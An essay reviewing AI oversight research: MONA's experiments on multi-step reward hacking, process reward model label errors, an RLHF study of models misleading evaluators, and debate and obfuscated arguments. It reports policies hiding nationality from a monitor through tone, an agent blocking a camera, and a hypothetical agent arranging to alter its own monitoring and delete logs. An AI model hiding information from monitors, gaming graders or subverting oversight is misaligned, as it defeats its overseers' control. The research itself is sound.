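The second environment tests whether a policy will pass itself hidden information. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any reference to it. The model then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone, with a reward of 1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

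Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow predicts the label 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time, with all Welsh applicants labelled "accept" and all English ones "reject". A policy that ignores nationality can therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

In five runs of each method, MONA reached roughly 0.4 and ordinary training went well beyond it. The monitor caught almost nothing, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary policy had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities across the applications greatly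 reduced the ordinary policy's score and left MONA's unchanged, which is strong evidence that nationality was driving the ordinary policy's decisions.

The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment Farquhar and colleagues accidentally set the monitor to reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary policy still hid nationality. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. MONA's advantage doesn't depend on that explanation, because MONA gives the summary no credit for the decision it leads to.

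The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. The designers want one box delivered, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both in. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the extra moves subtract at most 0.5 points, less than the second box adds.

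To calculate approval, Farquhar and colleagues first computed a policy that delivers one box as intended. They then scored each action by how well that policy could do afterwards. Blocking the camera earns little approval because it only delays such a policy.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Under ordinary training, a small neural network hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast but don't come from a new full-scale training run. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the training removed that behavior.

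The grid also allows intermediate designs, in which the policy optimizes rewards over the next few steps and relies on approval beyond them. Looking further ahead tended to improve performance but brought back the hacking. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the policy had to look further ahead to perform well, though some settings still gave good performance without hacking. The range of safe settings was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. A developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't know how many steps it takes and would have to guess conservatively.

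These experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive for multi-step hacking. They are weaker evidence on whether approval can guide a long project. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and their judges did very little forecasting, since one ignored test coverage and the other checked only for nationality. The grid task requires longer plans, but its approval came from a policy that already had the right solution.

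### How much gaming the judge matters

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, a policy could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the stored answer without solving the problem. A chatbot rewarded for each reply can still flatter users. Under advance approval, the policy still learns to make proposals that look better than they are.

Byrnes expects this to get worse as training continues. Judges score a proposal higher when they understand the reason for it, so the AI learns to explain itself. Its explanations then become more elaborate and subtly manipulative, and may turn into disinformation on points the judge can't check. Farquhar and colleagues likewise warn that letting an agent argue for its actions can make single-step hacking more likely.

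Karnofsky's reply is that a tendency to oversell proposals is not the kind of behavior that leads to AI escaping human control. Byrnes largely accepts this, and regards manipulating a judge into giving a high score as much less bad than manipulating one into helping the AI escape. (He remains skeptical of the method overall, because of the goals a model might develop and how little it might be able to do.)

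I
think there is a good reason behind the reply.

An AI that deceives a judge about one proposal is rewarded as soon as the judge gives the score, and the deception takes no money, computing power or lasting influence. An AI that games an outcome may have to keep up a false appearance for as long as anyone is measuring, which rewards it for disabling monitors and acquiring resources.

The reply covers loss of control better than it covers ordinary harm. A persuasive but unsound plan for a drug trial could injure patients while the AI stays fully under control. The distinction also becomes less clear when the proposals concern oversight itself, such as when developers ask an AI to redesign its own monitoring. Training would favor redesigns that look good, not ones that weaken the monitoring, but a judge who can't tell a sound redesign from a weak one might approve the weak one. Byrnes also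 suggests that skill at influencing audits could carry over to other kinds of manipulation.

### When one step can do great harm

The argument that single-step hacking is less dangerous holds only if no single step can do too much damage. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping steps safely smaller than the smallest one that could have an unacceptable effect. For a weak system, a step may still be a long stretch of work. They concede that for a system far more capable than people, the limit could be severe and nobody knows where it lies.

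If an AI proposes 5,000 lines of code at a time, a single proposal could contain a complete hidden vulnerability, and training would reinforce it if it made the program look better to the judge. If the judge scores 100 lines at a time, a vulnerability that needs several pieces has to span several proposals, and the first piece gets no credit for what the last one achieves. Smaller steps turn some single-step hacks into multi-step hacks, which MONA is designed to discourage. But some actions, such as sending a large payment, can't be usefully split up.

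Occasional audits also don't reliably block harmful actions. In the scheme Byrnes describes, audits supply a training signal, and most proposals go ahead without anyone reading them. A developer could require approval for every high-stakes step, but a person or an automated system would first have to identify those steps, and a judge could still approve a harmful one by mistake.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid multi-step hacks. Each step of a harmful plan might look best to the judge, or the model might pursue such a plan for reasons that its training didn't directly reward. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that training no longer searches for these plans, and they consider finding one by accident much less dangerous.

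### When the judge learns from outcomes

Advance approval also fails if outcomes get back into the reward through the judge. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a frozen model, which was no longer being trained, make a decision from each summary, and using the result as the approval for that summary. Although the policy still optimized only one step at a time, it learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone and its decisions then matched the labels more often.

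A more accurate forecaster can cause the same problem. Suppose the judge consults a prediction market on how well each summary will score. Traders may notice the concealed nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The judge then approves the summary and unknowingly rewards the hack. This is why Farquhar and colleagues prefer a judge who estimates an action's usefulness without seeing what the AI does next, so an action earns approval only if the judge can see why it helps.

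Judging actions before they are carried out rules out several easy ways of producing step rewards. Developers often estimate a step's value by having a model finish the task from that point many times and counting the successes. In math problems with known answers, the main risk of this method is rewarding bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. If the model can tamper with the measure of success, the same method would give high scores to steps that make tampering easier.

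Retraining the judge could have a similar effect more slowly. Suppose a company updates its judge every month on which approved proposals led to good results. If an AI's tampering made some results look good, the updated judge would learn to favor proposals like the ones that preceded the tampering. Each score would still come before the action, but over several months the AI would be learning from outcomes again. Judges who never learn from results avoid this problem but keep making the same forecasting mistakes.

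Heath made an early attempt to replace the ideal judge in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled episodes, one to predict intended behavior and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the policy never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal judge.

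The absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His judge also learned from examples in which the hacking was already labeled. Real developers would have no such labels for the hacks MONA is meant to prevent, because nobody can recognize them.

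## Why graders miss errors in individual steps

A PRM learns to repeat any mistake that appears consistently in its training labels. Developers get these labels from people who read the steps, models that do the same, and programs that count how often a model still reaches the right answer after a given step. Each source misses different errors.

### Labels from people

PRM800K, the dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, is the most widely used collection of human step labels. Lightman and colleagues gathered 1,085,590 labels and, after discarding quality checks and unfinished tasks, kept about 800,000, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They instructed graders to label a step "neutral" if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct and contained only computations that are easy to verify, "positive" if it also made progress toward the solution, and "negative" otherwise.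 Read literally, this rule gives a correct step the same label as a false one if it contains a calculation that is hard to verify, so the labels partly measure how easy a step is to check.

Before the main phase, each labeler took a 30-question test. OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with its researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, and later removed people whose labeling quality fell too far.

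The labelers also had a lot of help. They saw the correct final answer to each problem, though not a worked solution. Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so only about 13% of solutions in the main phase reached the right one. A labeler who sees a solution end in 15 when the answer is 14 knows that it contains a mistake and can keep looking. Someone grading a research plan has no known answer to check against, so PRM800K probably shows human step grading under favorable conditions.

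Even experts had trouble grading solutions to harder problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test of 3,400 solutions, each labeled with the position of its first error, if it has one. Their annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but hesitated so much over unfamiliar competition problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined when the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed.

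Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions in this way. Even among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%. They acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include the hardest ones to judge. Scores on ProcessBench therefore probably overstate how well a grader would do on everything a model writes.

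### Labels from counting successes

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use a method called Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues the solution $K$ times from step $t$, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's score is

$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the correct answer}}{K}.$$

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations and labeled a step correct if at least one succeeded. They dropped all steps after the first one labeled wrong.

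This score estimates how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is true. In the face-mask problem, a model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct answer. If just one of eight attempts recovered like this, that line would be labeled correct.

Suppose a model recovers from a certain wrong step 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is then 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the step will usually be marked correct. Now suppose a problem is so hard that the model solves it only 5% of the time, even from a sound step. The chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the sound step will usually be marked as an error. The method therefore tends to miss errors in problems that are easy for the model, and to mark sound steps as errors in hard ones. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more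 successes, raising the threshold in steps of one eighth, but their PRMs got worse.

The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, although a step's correctness shouldn't. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that this dependence produces both kinds of mislabeling. A wrong step can get undeserved credit when the model corrects the mistake in its continuation, so Xie and colleagues use another model to look for such corrections and lower the score. This problem should grow as models get better at correcting themselves, since more of their continuations will recover from a wrong step. Weak models also cause mislabeling, and *SCAN* (2025) attributes the misestimated labels mainly to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations.

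Outside mathematics, outcomes often enter the reward despite advance approval, which is supposed to keep them out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct, so developers estimate this from eventual outcomes.

### Labels from a model that reads the steps

A model that judges each step directly doesn't need an answer key, and giving it one can hurt. When Rahman and colleagues showed their judge the correct final answer, it tended to mark flawed steps correct if the solution reached that answer and sound steps incorrect if it didn't. PRMs trained on these labels did slightly worse on ProcessBench than PRMs trained on votes the same judge cast without seeing the answer. The people who labeled PRM800K also saw final answers and may have had the same bias, but they mostly saw solutions with wrong answers, which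 would have pushed them toward finding errors.

Rahman and colleagues checked their labels by annotating 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the judge's decisions. A single verification by the judge matched their annotations on 76% of steps, and a majority vote of 16 verifications matched on 89%.

Voting helped, but the majority still disagreed with Rahman and colleagues on 11% of steps. If the 16 verifications had made independent mistakes, each with a 24% chance of being wrong on any step, the majority would have been wrong on only 1% or 2% of steps. So most of the remaining disagreements probably involve steps that the judge consistently gets wrong, or steps on which Rahman and colleagues were mistaken. Voting doesn't remove consistent errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them during training.

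Graders also find it harder to agree on steps that have no definite truth value. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for documents before answering a question, reports 84% agreement between a judge's labels on 50 complete attempts and a check by hand. An audit with a frontier model measured agreement on each type of step using kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, though the last figure is rough because reasoning made up a tenth of the audit. The paper says agreement on reasoning was low because deciding whether a stretch of thinking provides new useful information is subjective. Graders face the same question with many steps in planning or research.

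### Which errors get through

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on each kind of label and compared them on ProcessBench. Each PRM had to identify the first wrong step in flawed solutions and find no errors in solutions whose steps were all correct. The benchmark's F1 score, $2ab/(a+b)$, combines the two success rates, $a$ and $b$, and is low if either rate is low.

| Source of the training labels | Training samples | First errors found, grade-school problems | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions cleared, Omni-MATH | Average F1 over four problem sets |
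|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| A model as judge | 860,000 | 44.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 62.3% | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |

The PRM trained on continuations did best on grade-school problems and worst on Olympiad-level ones, where it missed most errors and rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. This is expected from the arithmetic above. The PRM trained on a judge's labels rarely rejected sound solutions but missed most errors.

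The comparison between these two PRMs is fair because they were trained on the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, so some of their advantage may come from that difference. But training on them still gave better results with less than a third of the data, all of it on problems from MATH, which are easier than Omni-MATH's.

Process supervision should help most with solutions that have a correct answer but contain a wrong step, because an answer check can't catch them. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The MATH figure is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wang and colleagues that models very rarely solve such problems through invalid reasoning. Part of the difference may be that Zheng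 and colleagues counted any faulty step, including a missing justification, even if the answer didn't depend on it.

The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 28.2% of the 259 Omni-MATH cases of this type. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of continuation labels, found it in 1.2%. This second PRM had learned from labels based on whether a step led to the right answer, and every step in these solutions did.

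Some PRMs seem to have become outcome graders. Zhang and colleagues looked at which step in each solution received the lowest score, since that score largely determines the solution's rank. Four of the public PRMs they examined each gave the lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The usual test of a PRM measures how often the solutions it selects have correct answers, which doesn't reveal this weakness. With eight solutions per problem, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' continuation labels scored 65.9%, against 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. A developer who relied on this test to choose between them would have picked the PRM that was much worse at finding errors. A simple majority vote on the answers beat both, at 66.2%.

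### How missed errors affect the solutions that pass

Suppose a policy writes 20-step solutions, and 30% of these solutions contain exactly one wrong step. The grader catches a wrong step 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. A solution passes only if the grader flags nothing. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the grader's decisions on different steps are independent.

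A sound solution passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A flawed one passes with probability 0.20 × 0.95¹⁹, or 7.5%. Of all solutions, 25.1% are sound and pass, while 2.3% are flawed and pass. About 8% of the solutions that pass are therefore flawed. In general, if $f$ is the share of flawed solutions, $c$ the rate at which the grader catches wrong steps and $a$ the rate at which it flags right ones, the flawed share among passing solutions is

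$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-a)}.$$

The number of steps cancels out of the share of passing solutions that are flawed, and the false alarm rate barely affects it. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% lowers the share only from 8.3% to 8.0%, although more than twice as many sound solutions would pass. The catch rate matters far more. If graders caught 50% of errors instead of 80%, about 18% of passing solutions would be flawed.

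So far the policy hasn't adapted to the grader. Suppose now that developers train the policy on the grader's verdicts, and that the grader misses a fifth of errors because they are of a kind it can never detect. At best, the policy would stop making the detectable errors and nothing else would change. Only 6% of its solutions would then be flawed, as would about 6% of those that pass. At worst, the policy would make errors as often as before, but only ones the grader can't detect. About 31% of the solutions that pass would then be flawed, slightly more than the 30% among all solutions, because the grader would still flag some correct steps by mistake but never the incorrect step in a flawed solution.

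A policy can earn more reward by learning to be right or by learning to hide its mistakes, and the grader's verdicts don't distinguish between the two. Which one training produces depends on which is easier for the policy to learn.

### Does training hide errors from people?

In some mathematics experiments, policies trained with process reward models (PRMs) have earned rising scores while producing almost no correct answers. It is less clear whether people lose track of errors in the same way. The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally trains a policy against a model of human judgments. The graders in this experiment judged complete outputs, but like people who judge steps, they had to find subtle mistakes in limited time.

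In one task, a seven-billion-parameter language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Native English speakers had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. Students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

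Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the reading task. One came from a model of how people had judged arguments, and the other from a model of the preferences expressed by users of a public chatbot site. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied heavily on simple tests.

Training barely improved correctness, but people approved the outputs more often. To isolate the effect on mistakes, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators' approval of these wrong outputs rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reading reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

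The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness didn't explain the change. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

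Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

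The jump from 41% to 65% is therefore not a sound estimate of how quickly ordinary training erodes human oversight. The reward alone creates the incentive, since the policy loses no reward for an error that the grader misses. It is still unclear how often ordinary training finds such errors, and how much better people would do if they graded single steps.

### Critiques and second checks

One reply to these objections is to have a model explain what is wrong with a step, so that a person can check the explanation instead of searching for the mistake. One ProcessBench problem is to find a whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 such that $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. A model correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then writes that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. The two sides have opposite signs, and the error leads the solution toward 28 when the answer is 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning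 model from 2024, found this error by trying θ = 30° and comparing the two cosines. Someone who would have missed the error can repeat that test in a few seconds.

Models that reason before giving a verdict also did better on ProcessBench than most PRMs. QwQ averaged an F1 of 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9, while the best public PRM tested, other than one Zheng and colleagues trained themselves, scored 42.1. Even so, o1-mini failed to locate the first error in about a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A critique helps a person with the errors it identifies, but if it identifies none, the person must still search for errors and may do so less carefully.

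These are old models, and their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Liu and colleagues found that models that reason better also judge reasoning better, at least in mathematics and coding, so graders should improve as models do. But the models being graded also improve and take on harder problems. Nearly every grader in the ProcessBench comparison, including o1-mini, did worse on the Olympiad-level problems than on the grade-school ones.

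Developers can also check the grader's work. Rahman and colleagues had a model verify a solution, criticize its own verification for missed errors and false alarms, and then combine the two into a revised verdict. PRMs trained on the revised verdicts did better than those trained on single verifications, but not as well as those trained on a step-by-step vote across 16 verifications. The same model did all three tasks, so if it can't recognize an error in the solution, it will probably miss that error when reviewing the verification too.

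Combining graders that fail for different reasons is more promising. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the continuation method and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They then applied the filter to a larger pool of solutions and trained a seven-billion-parameter PRM with an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3 and found 64.5% of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers.

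These large gains show that much of the problem lies in the labels and can be fixed. But the method discards solutions on which the two graders disagree. ProcessBench's annotators did much the same with solutions they couldn't settle, so neither the training data nor the test contains many disputed cases. The filter also keeps solutions in which both graders miss the same error, because the graders agree.

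### Formal checking

A program that checks logic has no bias toward confident or fluent writing. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes two ways to label steps with such programs, without human labelers. The first, for logic problems, turns each step into a separate inference and uses Z3, an automated logic solver, to check whether it is valid. The second, for word problems at about grade-school level, uses Isabelle, which verifies mathematical proofs written in its own formal language.

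Formal checkers can verify only statements written in their formal language, so a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, first translates the word problems into it. If the translation is wrong, the checker's result is reliable but applies to a different problem. In the mask solution, the last calculation, 6 × 2 = 12, was correct, but the text explaining it mistakenly said there are "2 days in a day". A translation that kept only the arithmetic would pass the check. A step can also follow validly from an earlier false one, so checking each inference separately is weak evidence for a conclusion unless the starting points are also right.

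In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, each building block of a program declares its input and output types, and software checks every step against these declarations. These structural checks are exhaustive and need no trained grader. They can confirm that a function returned a list of dates when it should have, but not that those were the right dates to look up.

Nobody has a formal language for the steps in most of the work that process supervision is meant to make safe, such as judging whether a study is relevant or an email is appropriate. Developers can train a PRM on formally checked examples and hope that it also grades ordinary prose accurately, but then a learned model is doing the grading again, without the formal checker's guarantee.

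## How acceptable steps can lead to a wrong conclusion

Even if graders approve only steps that deserve approval, the conclusion can still be wrong, and a plan made of approved actions can still do harm. This problem matters most for Ought's subtask systems, but every version of process supervision needs a way to use judgments of individual steps to decide whether to trust the whole.

### Small chances of error

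A grader rarely knows for certain that a step is right. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and its conclusion follows only if they are all right. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The grader has good reason to approve each step, even though the argument probably contains a mistake.

The errors may not be independent. If all the steps depend on the same reading of the question, they might be right or wrong together, and the whole argument would be right 99% of the time. At the other extreme, every argument might contain exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the 100. Each step would still be right 99% of the time, but the whole would never be right. If step $i$ is wrong with probability $\epsilon_i$, all that anyone can guarantee without knowing how the errors are related is

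$$P(\text{all steps right}) \ge 1 - \sum_i \epsilon_i,$$

which is 0 in this case. With steps that are 99.9% reliable, the guarantee rises to 90%. A difference of less than one percentage point per step therefore separates a worthless guarantee from a useful one, and few graders are accurate enough to measure it.

Multiplying a PRM's step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, can in principle show how the risk of error accumulates across a solution. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are, the product is exactly the probability that every step is right, even when errors are not independent. A hundred steps scored at 0.99 would then have only about a 37% chance of all being right. If training rewards each step separately, the reward does not reflect this accumulated risk, because 0.99 is a high score for a single step.

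*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a version of this problem. An author believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes, and says in the preface, that this one contains at least one false statement. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but his beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even though the whole set is not, and he accepts that this consequence is awkward.

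The author in the preface paradox believes each claim in his book but still expects some mistakes, because readers corrected his earlier books. A grader who marks 100 steps "correct" but never learns how past arguments turned out lacks this evidence from results, and may not know how often arguments made of good-looking steps fail.

### Words and figures that drift

Sometimes each step is acceptable as an approximation, but the errors compound. Rounding a cost down by 1% is harmless in most estimates, but doing so at each of 70 successive steps leaves about half the true figure.

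A word's meaning can also shift between steps. Suppose the person in Ought's example, who is considering iron supplements, has iron stores at the low end of the normal range. An assistant writes that her iron stores are low, that low iron stores indicate iron deficiency, that iron deficiency causes anemia, and that iron supplements help people with this kind of anemia. A doctor might accept each sentence. But "low" means low-normal in the first sentence and below normal in the second, and only a more severe deficiency causes anemia, so the argument doesn't support giving her supplements.

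When a word's meaning shifts gradually over an argument, comparing each sentence with the one before it reveals only a small change. To see the full shift, someone has to compare the word's last use with its first.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments that tested this method with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could say something ambiguous early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient.

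Their remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a dishonest debater must either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. People can't be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Developers could question saved copies of a policy in the same way.

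### True steps that leave something out

An argument can also mislead by omission. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a social-science project. Nobody tells the agent not to calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyze the most surprising one.

Suppose a teaching method has no effect on anyone, and an AI agent tests it on 200 groups of pupils at the usual 5% significance level. About ten groups will appear to show an effect by chance. The agent writes up one of them, using real data, a suitable test and correct arithmetic. A grader reading the report could approve every step, because the report omits the other 199 tests.

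A grader who saw the agent's full record of work would find those tests, but not evidence that the agent never looked for. If a legal memo accurately describes five favorable cases but omits the unfavorable ones, a grader has to know the law or redo the research to notice.

Debate gives someone else a reason to find the missing evidence, but the rules must let that person use it. In Barnes and Christiano's structured debates, the honest side had to choose one of the opponent's claims to dispute. When all the claims were correct and only their overall implication was misleading, the honest side had no false claim to choose. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which side's answer was better given everything in that round, so that the honest side could dispute the implication itself.

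Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which correct claims to make, how to frame them and in what order. They analyzed a form of debate in which a debater reports a probability at each step and loses a challenge only if the report is too far off. Within that tolerance, the debater can shift its reports to convey information about an unrelated question. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without affecting the verdict.

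This is a mathematical result about how much information a debate can carry, so it is only weak evidence that people would be misled. Holland and colleagues also propose looking for persistent tilts over several rounds. This partial remedy limits how far a debater can tilt its reports but gives the verifier more work.

### Harmless actions that form a harmful plan

The same problem affects actions. Over a month, an AI agent that maintains a company's software might get permission to edit the installation scripts, move the logs to a cheaper service that deletes them after a week, arrange for routine changes to install automatically at weekends, and ask to update the settings of the monitoring program. Engineers make changes like these all the time, but together they would let the agent, on a Saturday and without review, alter the program that monitors it. The record would be deleted a week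 later.

Some harms of this kind are easy to catch because they add up. If an agent splits a large purchase into ten payments that are each just below the approval limit, a grader can catch it by keeping a running total. Harms that depend on a particular combination of actions are harder to catch. A set of 100 actions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and a grader would have to recognize the few that matter.

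Advance approval makes training less likely to teach such a plan, but it doesn't help if the model pursues the plan anyway or if the actions combine in a way nobody intended. In those cases, safety depends on whether the judge of the last action takes the earlier ones into account.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In all the examples so far, a well-informed person who examined the whole argument or plan would have a good chance of finding the problem. Barnes and Christiano discovered that this isn't always true, and they call this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem.

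Their debates were about physics questions. They chose judges who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easier physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them. The debaters broke their answers into smaller claims, and the debate moved from one disputed claim to another until it reached one the judge could decide.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that the honest debater would lead the judge to the mistake in a dishonest argument. But a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, without either knowing where the mistake was. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying.

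To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each assertion in the same way.

An example from formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false statement $F$, choose a statement $A$ that is 50% likely to be true and assert two things:

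$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is false, the first assertion is false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one assertion is false, but nobody who is unsure about $A$ can tell which. Splitting each assertion in the same way gives four, with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, each with a less than 0.1% chance of being the false one.

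This is the extreme case from the arithmetic above, in which the argument as a whole is always wrong even though nearly every step is right. Checking 50 of the 1,024 assertions at random would find the false one only about 5% of the time. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

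The honest arguments for these physics questions were also long and fragile. In two partly completed examples, less than half the argument contained around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favor the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect this.

They support their conclusion with examples and their debaters' experience, not a measured success rate. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the examples are enough to show that a dishonest argument doesn't need a step that looks suspicious.

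Reading every step avoids the sampling problem, but only if someone can write all the steps out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own version is short. Reading every step also doesn't help when the steps are claims that reading can't settle. Suppose a debater says that a huge number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but identifying the false claim would require finding a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for the largest numbers.

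### A debate that doesn't require finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that an honest debater can win without finding the mistake. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.

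Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's estimate for a claim and the estimates he later gives for its parts. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates for the parts. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when Bob's errors are finally revealed.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, and Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which. The main claim needs all ten to be true, so he can give it a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 90% chance. If Alice doesn't know which subclaim is false either, she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she does the same with that subclaim, his next error will be about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of the error, so she earns very little. In the older form of debate, Bob would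 have had to name the false subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn it. Second, for any dishonest strategy Alice might use, some Bob does well against it on average without needing too much more computation than she does. This second guarantee holds even if her argument is unstable.

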